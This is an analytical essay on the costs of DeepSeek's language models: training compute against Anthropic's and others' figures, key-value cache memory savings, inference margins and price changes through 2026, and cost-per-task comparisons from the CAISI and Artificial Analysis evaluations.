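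Anthropic could reply that both versions probably relied on the same expensive training run. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. If the October version was the June model with better post-training, it cost almost the same, and nearly all of the spending happened when Amodei said it did.

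That answers the objection about dates but creates another problem. Anything Anthropic learned between June and October is part of 2024's progress, which Amodei's yearly factor already allows for. If he also credited it to Sonnet through the discount, he counted it twice. The objection is therefore sound if he was thinking of the October version, which was current when he wrote.

### Sonnet's cost and Amodei's interests

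Anthropic is the only source for Sonnet's cost. Amodei also said that, contrary to rumor, the company did not use a larger or more expensive model to train it, so the cost of such a model does not need to be added. Willison (2025) reproduced a note from a writer whom Anthropic later told that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the next model in the series, had also cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The similar figure makes the range for the earlier model more believable but doesn't narrow it.

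It is also unclear what Anthropic's figure includes. If Sonnet cost $30 million and Anthropic paid $3 per GPU-hour instead of DeepSeek's assumed $2, it bought 10 million hours, which is 3.6 times as many as V3 used rather than 5.4 times. If the figure included failed runs or staff, the true ratio would be even smaller. Each of these possibilities would make V3 less remarkable and so favor Amodei's conclusion.

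As a competitor and an advocate of export controls, Amodei had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement. The Hugging Face commentary reported that people on Twitter had mocked him for failing to face reality. It added that he might have had an interest in treating R1 as less important than V3, because Anthropic did not yet sell a reasoning model. The author still thought Amodei had made some very good points.

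Amodei's interests are a reason to check his argument, but most of it does not depend on his word. Mertens and colleagues do not sell a model, and their data support a yearly factor close to his. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) likewise treats V3 as part of a pattern in which models become about three times cheaper to develop each year. Only Sonnet's cost and the discount depend on Amodei's word, but those two inputs determine the result.

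### A comparison with disclosed computation

Meta disclosed the GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, so a comparison with that model avoids both problems. Karpathy made this comparison in his post on V3's release, which Willison quotes. He wrote that this level of ability was "supposed to require" clusters of about 16,000 GPUs.

Llama came out five months before V3 and took 11.5 times as much computation. If the computation needed falls fourfold a year, the expected saving over five months is 1.8-fold. Even if it falls tenfold a year, the expected saving is only 2.6-fold. V3 also did better on most benchmarks, so the saving doesn't need to be adjusted down for weaker performance. By this measure, V3 was far beyond the curve. Epoch AI described the tenfold difference as an example of a threefold yearly pattern, but that doesn't fit a gap of five months.

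The most likely explanation is that Llama was well behind the curve. Scher's critic said Meta had used sheer computation to make up for Llama's inefficient methods. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, which matched or beat Llama on several tests, took only about twice as much computation as V3. Epoch AI estimates that the closed model GPT-4o took 3 to 15 times as much computation as V3, but that range is too wide to settle the question.

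These comparisons help explain why well-informed people disagreed in January 2025. Researchers who knew only the published models saw costs fall about tenfold within months. Amodei compared V3 with a model whose cost he knew but most of those researchers did not. V3 was a large advance on what open-model developers had published, but at most a moderate one on what the best US companies could probably do.

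### Whether US companies followed

Amodei made a testable forecast that if V3 was an ordinary point on the cost-reduction curve, US companies would soon reach the same point without copying DeepSeek. He told ChinaTalk that several companies would produce models of V3's quality "very cheaply" while also spending much more on stronger ones.

The clearest test came from OpenAI, which in August 2025 released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Training the larger model took 2.1 million H100-hours, according to OpenAI's model card. At $2 an hour, that would cost $4.2 million, a quarter less than V3. The model is a mixture of experts that uses about 4% of its parameters for each token, compared with 5.5% for V3.

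gpt-oss-120b was also a much stronger model. It is a reasoning model, and Epoch AI estimates that reasoning methods allow a developer to cut pre-training about tenfold for the same performance. At fourfold a year, a model as good as V3 should have cost 2.3 times less by August 2025. OpenAI saved 1.3-fold in GPU-hours, so its model was on the curve if its extra ability was worth a further factor of 1.8, which it very probably was.

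The smaller model needed just over a tenth as many hours. Epoch AI compared it with GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained with a similar amount of computation five years earlier. The newer model did far better on MMLU, and the difference implies a two- to fivefold improvement each year.

Neither result proves that OpenAI could have built V3 for $5.6 million in 2024. OpenAI may have trained the gpt-oss models partly on outputs from its larger models, in which case the GPU-hours for gpt-oss exclude much of the real cost. The gpt-oss models also came out more than seven months after DeepSeek published its methods. The forecast that US companies would follow was right, but Amodei's claim that they would do so without copying is harder to judge.

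OpenAI's leading models also became cheaper for a time. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training GPT-4.5 cost around $200 million and calculates that GPT-5, a better model, took less computation. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 used about a fifth as much computation as Grok 4, a model of similar ability that the US company xAI had released a month earlier. So the difference between two US companies' models could be as large as the likely difference between Sonnet and V3.

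The other half of the forecast, that companies would spend their savings on stronger models, also fits the longer trend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year.

### Later Chinese models

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025. It has about a trillion parameters, of which it uses 32 billion for each token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens:

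6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about 10% less than V3. In November 2025 CNBC cited an unnamed source as saying that Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version, cost $4.6 million to train. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, replied that the number was not official and that the cost was hard to quantify because much of it went into research and experiments.

The number is plausible for a final training run. At V3's training speed and $2 per GPU-hour, pre-training K2 would cost about $4.8 million. Like DeepSeek's $5.576 million, the number leaves out the other costs of developing the model. If it is roughly right, a second Chinese company had trained a stronger model than V3 for slightly less within seven months, so V3's cost was no longer unusual.

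DeepSeek made large gains without using much more training compute. A commenter on Scher's analysis cites Epoch AI's estimate that training DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 15% more than V3's pre-training. V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the benchmark index that Scher used. No model in his data had reached 50 on that index before August 2025.

By 2026 some analysts believed that Chinese developers had a lasting cost advantage. *China’s AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (Li, 2026) reports an estimate by the bank UBS that leading Chinese models cost about a tenth as much to train as comparable foreign ones. The reasons given include smaller models and sparser mixtures of experts. Chinese developers activate up to about 10% of a model's parameters, compared with an estimated 15% to 30% for some US models.

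Li's article doesn't explain how UBS calculated the ratio or which models it considered comparable. For two models with the same total number of parameters, activating 10% instead of 15% to 30% would reduce training computation by a factor of only 1.5 to 3. Timing could account for much of the remaining difference. A developer that matches a rival's model a year later needs a quarter as much computation if costs fall fourfold a year, and a tenth as much if they fall tenfold. A tenfold difference in cost is therefore possible even if Chinese and US companies are equally efficient at any given moment.

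## What it costs DeepSeek to serve its models, and what it charges

DeepSeek's serving costs are low largely because its models need little memory for each user. The company's published figures, and margins that insiders gave to the press, suggest it has charged customers several times what it costs to process their requests. But the free chatbot earns nothing, and research costs far more than sales bring in, so the company as a whole loses money. In August 2026 it raised its prices sharply, probably in part because it was short of chips.

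### Memory for earlier tokens

A language model generates one token at a time, and at each step attention relates the newest token to the earlier ones. Each layer does this using two sets of numbers for every earlier token: a key, which helps determine how relevant that token is, and a value, which holds the information the model takes from it. Recomputing them at every step would waste a lot of computation, so the software keeps them in the chip's memory, in what is called the key-value cache.

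The cache grows in proportion to the length of the conversation, which makes memory a bottleneck, as *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) points out. All users of a chip share one copy of the model's parameters, but each conversation needs its own cache. Once the caches fill the memory, the chip can't take on more users, so its hourly cost is split among fewer of them. Long caches also slow the chip down, because the speed at which it can generate text depends mainly on how fast it can read memory, as Zhao and colleagues explain.

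Attention runs in many parallel "heads", each of which would normally have its own keys and values. Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 72B save memory by making groups of heads share them, at some cost in quality. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention instead compresses the keys and values of all the heads into one short list of numbers, called a latent vector. The model learns the compression during training, and the cache holds only the compressed list. For V3, this comes to 576 numbers in each layer:

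61 layers × 576 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 70,000 bytes per token

Patel and colleagues write that the method, which dates from V2, shrinks the cache by about 93.3% compared with standard attention, and they call it a key reason for DeepSeek's low prices. The method alone probably saves less. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a later model, implies that DeepSeek's first model needed about 389,000 bytes of cache per token, so V3's cache is 82% smaller. Also storing each number in about 6 bits instead of 16 would bring the reduction to 93%.

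### Memory for one long conversation

In a conversation of 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, V3's cache takes up about 7 GB, at 70,272 bytes per token. Llama 3.1 405B's cache would take up 52 GB, most of the 80 GB of memory on an H800.

The last column of the table shows how many such conversations fit into 600 GB. Two servers with eight H800s each have about that much memory left after loading V3's parameters at one byte per parameter. Servers need some of this memory for other purposes, so the numbers are upper limits.

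| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens | Conversations in 600 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 52 GB | 11 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 328 KB | 33 GB | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 7.0 GB | 85 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 3.6 KB | 0.36 GB | about 1,700 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 KB | 0.09 GB | about 6,700 |

At these lengths, memory would no longer limit the two newest models, because the chips would reach their maximum calculating speed first. The saving also matters less in short conversations. In early 2025, the average cache on DeepSeek's service held 4,989 tokens, which take up only 0.35 GB with V3. The saving matters most for agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out long tasks and may need to keep hundreds of thousands of tokens available.

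### V4 and V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 in two sizes, Pro and Flash. Latent attention had already made each cache entry smaller, and V4 also reduced the number of entries. Some layers merge the entries of several neighboring tokens into one and then read only the most relevant merged entries. Other layers merge the entries of many more tokens and read all the merged entries. The most recent tokens stay uncompressed. For a text of one million tokens, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) estimates that Pro needs 10% as much cache as its predecessor, V3.2, and Flash needs 7%. Pro also needs 27% as much computation to generate each token at that length, although it has more active parameters than V3.2.

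V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, cut the cache to about a quarter of the size of V4-Flash's. Several layers share one set of cache entries instead of each keeping its own, and the shared entries use 4 bits per number where V4 used 8. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports only a marginal loss of quality from the 4-bit format, though that is DeepSeek's own assessment. The model's main network has 552 billion parameters, almost twice as many as V4-Flash, and they take up more memory. With many users, the memory saved on caches outweighs this increase, because users share the parameters but each needs a separate cache.

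The new design also makes input cheaper to process. Most input tokens pass through only the first half of the layers, so the model uses 8 billion parameters for each input token and 16 billion for each output token.

Providers can save a cache to disk and reload it when a customer sends the same text again, as agents constantly do with their instructions and files. DeepSeek charged about a quarter of its normal input price for cached input on R1, and charges a fiftieth on V4.1-Flash, whose saved caches are an eighth the size of V4-Flash's. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, gives the example of an agent that rereads 500,000 tokens a hundred times. The cached reads would cost $0.15 on V4.1-Flash outside peak hours, $20 on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $25 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

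### The suspicion of a subsidy

In January 2025 Patel and colleagues thought that DeepSeek was serving its models "at cost to gain market share". They accepted that latent attention had made serving cheaper, but gave no calculation of the cost. They observed that Google charged less for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a comparable reasoning model, than DeepSeek charged for R1, and that Google was unlikely to be selling at cost. If Google was making a profit at that price, R1's price was not low enough to be evidence of a subsidy, though Google designs its own chips and may have had lower costs.

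DeepSeek published its numbers on 1 March 2025 in *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview*, a post on GitHub and the Chinese website Zhihu. The numbers covered all use of V3 and R1 over 24 hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, serving the models cost $87,072. DeepSeek also calculated what it would have earned if it had sold every token at R1's price.

| | Tokens | R1's price per million | Theoretical revenue |
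|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 342 billion | $0.14 | $48,000 |
| Other input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,000 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $368,000 |
| Total | 776 billion | | $562,000 |

This gave what DeepSeek called a cost profit margin of 545%:

($562,027 − $87,072) ÷ $87,072 ≈ 545%

The figure is a markup, which compares profit with cost. Gross margin, the more common measure, compares profit with revenue and can't exceed 100%. DeepSeek's theoretical gross margin was 84.5%.

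DeepSeek explained in the same post that its actual revenue was lower because V3 was cheaper than R1, customers got discounts at night, and the website and app were free, as Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) lists. Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* quotes DeepSeek describing actual revenue as "substantially lower", but the company did not say by how much.

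The calculation also leaves out the costs of research, training and staff. It counts chip costs only for the hours the chips spent serving users. According to The Decoder, DeepSeek used all its servers for this during the day and moved some to research and training at night.

### Checking the disclosure

The daily cost corresponds to 43,536 GPU-hours, or an average of 1,814 chips. DeepSeek also reported that each eight-chip server processed about 73,700 input tokens per second or generated about 14,800 output tokens per second. At those speeds, the day's work would have taken 227 servers, or 1,816 chips, so the numbers are consistent. But they all come from DeepSeek, which may have calculated some of them from the others.

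Dividing the cost between processing input and generating output gives about $0.30 per million output tokens and $0.06 per million input tokens, including cached ones. R1's output price was seven times its cost. At R1's prices, DeepSeek would have broken even at a rental price of $12.91 per GPU-hour, far above any realistic estimate for an H800.

DeepSeek's costs were low partly because its service was slow. Each user received only 20 to 22 tokens per second, which let each chip serve many people at once. According to SemiAnalysis's benchmark page *DeepSeek R1 · 每美元性能*, running R1 on Nvidia's newer B200 chips costs $0.66 per million tokens when each user gets 78 tokens per second, but $5.80 at 207. DeepSeek's reported cost is plausible next to the $0.66 figure, since its chips were older but its service was much slower.

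DeepSeek reportedly earned about $7 million in 2025, or 3% of its theoretical full-year revenue of $205 million. Serving users at the February rate for a year would have cost $32 million. Unless use fell by more than three-quarters after February, DeepSeek lost money on inference that year, as Patel and colleagues had thought. This was probably because most users paid nothing, not because DeepSeek charged paying customers too little.

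### The margins of 2026

More direct evidence comes from DeepSeek's gross margins for the first seven months of 2026, which The Information also covered in its August report, according to 智东西. DeepSeek kept 82.9% of its API revenue after paying the direct costs of serving those customers. (An API lets other companies' software use a model.) The company's overall gross margin was 44.6%.

The free chatbot probably explains the gap between the two figures. Total revenue was 475 million yuan, so a margin of 44.6% implies direct costs of 263 million. Even if all the revenue came from API sales, serving those customers would have cost only 81 million yuan. At least 182 million yuan, more than two-thirds of the direct costs, must have gone on something else, most likely serving free users.

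A gross margin leaves out research, training and most salaries, which is how a company can have a high one and still lose money:

Revenue − direct costs = 475 − 263 = 212 million yuan

Gross profit − other costs = 212 − 927 = −715 million yuan

The 927 million is the amount of other costs implied by the reported net loss of 715 million. DeepSeek's investors do subsidize its users in the sense that sales don't pay for the research that produced the models. But each additional API customer reduces the loss, because DeepSeek charges more for tokens than it costs to generate them.

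The margins come from unnamed sources and depend on what DeepSeek counts as a direct cost. If High-Flyer supplies chips cheaply, the true costs are higher. But they would have to be almost six times as high for API sales to lose money. Other hosts' prices for DeepSeek's models also suggest that DeepSeek was not selling below cost. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* lists that model for $0.09 per million input tokens and $0.18 per million output tokens, 36% less than DeepSeek charged before August. Doubleword offers only limited capacity at that rate and might be selling at a loss, but it has less reason to than DeepSeek because it did not develop the model.

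张 compares DeepSeek's API margin with gross margins of 39% at OpenAI in early 2026 and 40% at Anthropic in 2025, which Anthropic expected to rise to 63% in 2026. Those margins cover whole companies, so the comparable figure for DeepSeek is 44.6%. By that measure, DeepSeek was slightly ahead of OpenAI and well behind Anthropic's forecast. It earned that margin at much lower prices, which fits the evidence that its models are cheap to run.

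### Prices from R1 to V4.1-Flash

DeepSeek's prices fell in spring 2026 and then rose steeply. The table gives them in dollars per million tokens.

| Date | Model | Cached input | Other input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI o1 | – | 15.00 | 60.00 |
| January 2025 | R1 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 2.19 |
| April 2026 | V4-Flash | 0.028 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| April 2026 | V4-Pro, list price | 0.145 | 1.74 | 3.48 |
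| May 2026 | V4-Pro, 75% discount | 0.0036 | 0.435 | 0.87 |
| August 2026 | V4-Flash, peak | 0.014 | 0.44 | 1.32 |
| August 2026 | V4-Flash, off-peak | 0.007 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| August 2026 | V4-Pro, peak | 0.044 | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| August 2026 | V4-Pro, off-peak | 0.022 | 0.66 | 1.98 |
| September 2026 | V4.1-Flash, peak | 0.006 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| September 2026 | V4.1-Flash, off-peak | 0.003 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

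The discount on V4-Pro began as a promotion. On 7 May, the price tracker *LLM API 公開価格* listed it as ending on 31 May, but DeepSeek made it permanent on 22 May, according to karozieminski's *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified*. By then the company had also cut the price of cached input for both models to a tenth of what it was at launch. Jiang (2026), in *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*, writes that the permanent discount started a price war in China and forced rivals such as ByteDance and Tencent to cut their prices too.

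At the end of June DeepSeek told customers that it would double its prices during Beijing working hours. V4-Pro's output price would have risen from 6 to 12 yuan per million tokens at those times and stayed at 6 otherwise. The prices that took effect in mid-August were much higher, at 27 yuan in peak hours and 13.5 at other times, so even the off-peak price was above the peak price planned in June.

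Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, describes the change as an increase of more than four times. That is true of V4-Pro's peak-hour output price compared with its discounted price. Compared with V4-Pro's list price in April, peak-hour output rose by only 14% and input became cheaper, so the increase mostly reversed the discount. V4-Flash had never had such a discount, and its peak-hour output price rose to 4.7 times its April level.

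DeepSeek remained cheaper than its US rivals, but by less than in January 2025, when o1 cost 27 times as much as R1. After the August increase, Claude Opus 5 cost about six times as much as V4-Pro in peak hours and 13 times as much off-peak.

### Scarce capacity

DeepSeek said it was raising prices "to allocate resources more reasonably", and in June it had also mentioned service stability. The new price structure fits that explanation. Generating a token takes the same work at 10 in the morning as at midnight, so charging twice as much in the morning makes sense mainly if the chips are busier then. DeepSeek also limits each customer to 500 simultaneous requests for V4-Pro and 2,500 for V4-Flash, according to its *Models & Pricing*.

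The margins also suggest that DeepSeek was short of capacity. If it kept 83% of its API revenue at the old prices, it did not need to raise them to cover the cost of serving. A company with that margin and idle chips would normally want more customers, and raising prices drives some away. DeepSeek's heavy spending on servers and chips in 2026 is further evidence that it wanted more capacity.

Off-peak output also became more than twice as expensive, which scarcity at peak times doesn't explain. DeepSeek can use spare chips for research at night, so it may want to be paid more for giving them up. It also had financial reasons to charge more, because it was raising money and preparing to list its shares. Rai notes that Liang Wenfeng would have to consider investors' expectations for the first time. By September annualized revenue had reached $1 billion, up from less than $500 million a few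 months earlier, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. Its sources credited both the price increase and the models' continued popularity. Higher prices alone could account for a doubling, so the figure doesn't show whether customers were using more tokens.

V4.1-Flash brought some prices down again within a month. Compared with V4-Flash, cached input became 57% cheaper, other input about 32% cheaper and output only 9% cheaper. The cuts roughly follow the new design's savings. It needs much less memory for saved caches and less computation for input, but uses more parameters than V4-Flash for each output token. DeepSeek passed on part of what it saved, but even off-peak output still cost more than twice as much as in April.

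## What DeepSeek models cost per completed task

The strongest US models have cost from about 4 to more than 100 times as much per completed task as DeepSeek's models. Small US models of similar ability have been more expensive than DeepSeek's in some comparisons and cheaper in others.

### From tokens to tasks

As a formula, the cost of one task is:

cost per task = cached input × its price + other input × its price + output × its price

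Some attempts fail, and a customer who needs a correct result has to pay for those too:

cost per solved task = total spending ÷ number of tasks solved

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) defines the same quantity for a single problem as the expected cost of one attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds. A model that costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time costs 20 cents per success, and a model that never succeeds has an infinite cost. *Chinese Language Is Not More Efficient Than English in Vibe Coding* (2026) uses this formula to compare coding prompts written in different languages, because a language that uses fewer tokens can still cost more if it leads to more failures.

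The example below uses the April 2026 prices in a comparison by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that evaluates AI models for the US government. GPT-5.4 mini is one of OpenAI's smaller models.

| Tokens in the task | V4 Pro, price per million | V4 Pro, cost | GPT-5.4 mini, price per million | GPT-5.4 mini, cost |
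|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 cached input | $0.0145 | 0.3 cents | $0.075 | 1.5 cents |
| 20,000 other input | $1.74 | 3.5 cents | $0.75 | 1.5 cents |
| 10,000 output | $3.48 | 3.5 cents | $4.50 | 4.5 cents |
| Total | | 7.3 cents | | 7.5 cents |

V4 Pro is slightly cheaper here if both models generate the same amount of text, but it loses that advantage once it generates 7% more than GPT-5.4 mini. If V4 Pro generates 20,000 output tokens instead of 10,000, its cost rises to about 11 cents.

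The mix of tokens in the example is typical of coding agents. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the tokens in such runs and prices them at the rates for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Cached input made up 90% to 94% of the tokens but 27% to 38% of the spending. Output was about 3% of the tokens and at least half of the spending. V4 Pro would be 9% to 25% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini for an equal number of tokens, given the same mixes and CAISI's prices.

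Models rarely use the same number of tokens for the same task. Some reason at greater length, and each developer's software splits text into tokens differently. *Switchcraft* (2026), a paper on automatically choosing a model for each request, reports that Qwen-3.5-9B cost 29% more per request than OpenAI's GPT-5-nano despite its lower list price. Qwen split the same input into about twice as many tokens and generated more output.

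Models that are expensive per token can cost less per task than their token prices suggest. SemiAnalysis argues that "cost per task, not cost per token" determines pricing, citing Anthropic's Mythos as an example. Mythos cost five times as much per token as the company's Opus model, but it could solve the same problem with fewer tokens, which offset much of the difference.

### V3.1 and GPT-5 mini

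CAISI first compared costs in September 2025, when it tested three DeepSeek models and four US ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that one US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, while performing similarly across 13 benchmarks. The US model was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

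NIST summarized the result as "DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable U.S. models," but the evidence covers only one model from each country. The result is also an average over 13 benchmarks, so V3.1 may have been cheaper on some of them.

CAISI chose a small US model to match V3.1's performance and acknowledged that the cost comparison had limitations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Matching for ability makes sense, because a customer with easy work has no reason to pay for a stronger model. But the 35% figure compares V3.1 with one particularly economical competitor, not with GPT-5 or Anthropic's Opus 4, which CAISI also tested.

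Some retellings got the percentage wrong, including MeriTalk's, which said DeepSeek's models cost 35% more than the US model. If GPT-5 mini cost $65 for work that cost $100 on V3.1, then V3.1 was about 54% more expensive, so the mistake understated DeepSeek's extra cost in CAISI's test.

Princeton University's leaderboard for AI agents gives a more favorable result for the same model. V3.1 solved 20% of the tasks in CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, at a total cost of $12.55. *DeepSeek V3.1 (August 2025)* places it on the frontier of accuracy and cost for that benchmark, which means no model on the leaderboard was both more accurate and cheaper. One benchmark with one agent program hardly outweighs CAISI's 13 benchmarks, but it does show that V3.1 could be good value for someone willing to accept a low success rate.

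### V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini

In its next comparison, published in May 2026, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. V4 Pro ranged from 53% less expensive to 41% more expensive, and CAISI concluded that it was more cost-efficient than other models of similar ability.

CAISI calculated these costs by running V4 Pro on cloud servers it controlled and multiplying the number of tokens by DeepSeek's published prices. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a later report based on the same kind of testing, warns that the developers' own services might give different results. A customer's actual bill could also differ, for example because of caching. V4 Pro's cached input cost less than a hundredth as much as other input, but customers get that rate only when DeepSeek's service still has the earlier text stored.

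To choose a US model for comparison, CAISI excluded those that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. The two models were close in ability. V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's combined scale and GPT-5.4 mini scored 749, with overlapping margins of error. The 51-point difference means V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task are roughly a third higher.

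This procedure could bias the result in either direction. It compares DeepSeek with its toughest US competitor on price, so V4 Pro would probably have looked cheaper against a typical US model. But filtering by price per token can also exclude a model that is expensive per token but cheap per task, the kind SemiAnalysis described. If such a model existed, excluding it would have helped DeepSeek. Removing weaker models also helped DeepSeek on easy benchmarks, where a less capable, cheaper US model might have done just as well.

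CAISI then counted the cost of only the tasks that both models solved. This keeps a model from looking cheap just because it gives up quickly on hard problems, but it also leaves out the cost of failed attempts, which customers still pay.

How much this matters depends on the benchmark. On OTIS-AIME, a set of school competition problems, GPT-5.4 mini solved 90% and V4 Pro 97%, so the comparison covers the 87% or more that both solved. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges, each model solved about 32%, so the comparison covers at most a third of the challenges, and probably the easier ones. If one model generated much more text than the other when it was stuck, CAISI's figure understates that model's cost.

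Limits on tokens have a similar effect. CAISI stopped agents after one million weighted tokens on the hacking challenges and 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs. A model that needed more tokens than that to solve a task counts as having failed it, and the cost comparison leaves out that run. This favors whichever model is more prone to long runs.

CAISI left two of its nine benchmarks out of the cost comparison. It excluded PortBench, in which models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language, because partial credit leaves no clear set of tasks that both models solved, and CAISI's method could not yet handle that. It also excluded ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, because of technical problems running GPT-5.4 mini on it.

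Without them, five of the seven remaining benchmarks are mathematics and science questions, and only two involve agents. The questions have short prompts, so most of the cost is output. V4 Pro's output price was 23% lower than GPT-5.4 mini's, which makes it cheaper unless it generates at least 29% more tokens. Agents reread a lot of cached input, and V4 Pro's price for that was a fifth of GPT-5.4 mini's, so V4 Pro might also have been cheaper on PortBench. ARC-AGI-2 is harder to guess, but V4 Pro tends to reason at length, which would raise its cost on puzzles.

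DeepSeek's own price changes matter more than any of these choices. The example task above would have cost 9.9 cents at V4 Pro's launch price for cached input, which was ten times the price CAISI used. CAISI's prices also did not include the 75% discount. With the discount and the same number of tokens, V4 Pro would have been 65% to 88% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini across all seven benchmarks. At August's peak prices, the example task cost 7.5 cents, the same as on GPT-5.4 mini at its April prices.

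### Three cents a test

Artificial Analysis, a research firm in San Francisco, tests models on a collection of benchmarks called the Intelligence Index and publishes what the tests cost. It prices all the tokens a model uses, including those used on wrong answers, which CAISI's method leaves out. To get the cost per task, it divides the cost of each benchmark by its number of tasks, then averages the results using the index's weights. Unlike CAISI, it doesn't match models for ability.

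The April results for V4 were mixed. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) lists the cost of running the whole index:

| Model | Developer | Cost of the whole index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic (US) | $4,811 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) | $1,071 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot (China) | $948 |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai (China) | $544 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | DeepSeek (China) | $113 |
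| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek (China) | $71 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US) | $67 |

V4 Pro cost less than a quarter as much as Claude Opus 4.7. But Kimi K2.6 scored 54 to V4 Pro's 52 and was slightly cheaper, so DeepSeek's largest model was not the best value among Chinese models on these tests. V4 Pro also cost 15 times as much as V3.2, which had scored 42. It was one of the wordiest models the firm had tested, and its 190 million output tokens, at $3.48 per million, accounted for about $660 of its $1,071 total.

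At the end of July DeepSeek released an updated V4-Flash, and its price attracted more attention than its score. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) reports that DeepSeek charged 28 cents for an amount of output that cost $25 on Claude Opus 4.8. Those are prices per token. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026) gives Artificial Analysis's estimates of the cost per test, which also account for how many tokens each model used.

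| Model | Average cost per test | Multiple of V4-Flash | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | $0.03 | 1 | 50 |
| Kimi K3 | $0.86 | 29 | 57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | $1.86 | 62 | at least 59 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | $3.15 | 105 | at least 59 |

V4-Flash achieved this despite its long outputs. It generated 210 million output tokens on the index, compared with a median of 62 million for similarly priced models, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (max)*. At 28 cents per million, those tokens cost about $59 of the $72 total for the index.

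Kimi K3's output price of $15 per million tokens was 54 times that of DeepSeek's V4-Flash, but its cost per test was only 29 times as high. V4-Flash probably used about twice as many tokens, which cancelled roughly half of its price advantage.

The more than 100-fold difference in cost between V4-Flash and Claude Fable 5 was also brief. About two weeks later, DeepSeek introduced peak rates, at which the same tests would have cost about 13 cents each on V4-Flash and roughly 24 times as much on Claude Fable 5.

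The newest result is for the October version of V4.1-Flash, which Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* puts at 26 cents per task with a score of 45. These numbers are not comparable with those from August because Artificial Analysis had since changed the index and added harder tests. Cost per task rose almost ninefold between the two results, while DeepSeek's output price rose only about fourfold, so at least half of the increase must come from the new tests or from the model using more tokens on them.

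The 26-cent figure assumes peak prices, and a task would cost 13 cents at other times. V4.1-Flash ranked only 21st of 43 large open-weight models by cost per task, but second of 121 by score. It had also replaced V4 Pro as DeepSeek's strongest model. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reported that the September version had already scored higher than V4 Pro at about a quarter of the price per token.

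### How "100 times cheaper" and "costs more" can both be true

The figure of 100 compares V4-Flash with one of the most expensive models on sale, while CAISI's 35% compares V3.1 with one of the cheapest US models. The two results could both be true even of the same DeepSeek model, because US models differ so much in cost. In Artificial Analysis's April tests, Claude Opus 4.7 cost 72 times as much as gpt-oss-120b, another US model.

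The range is so wide that the choice of models can support almost any conclusion. In the same tests in the same month, Claude Opus 4.7, a US model, cost 68 times as much as DeepSeek's V3.2, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost 16 times as much as gpt-oss-120b, another US model. Neither comparison is much evidence of which country's developers are more efficient, because the models in each pair differ in ability.

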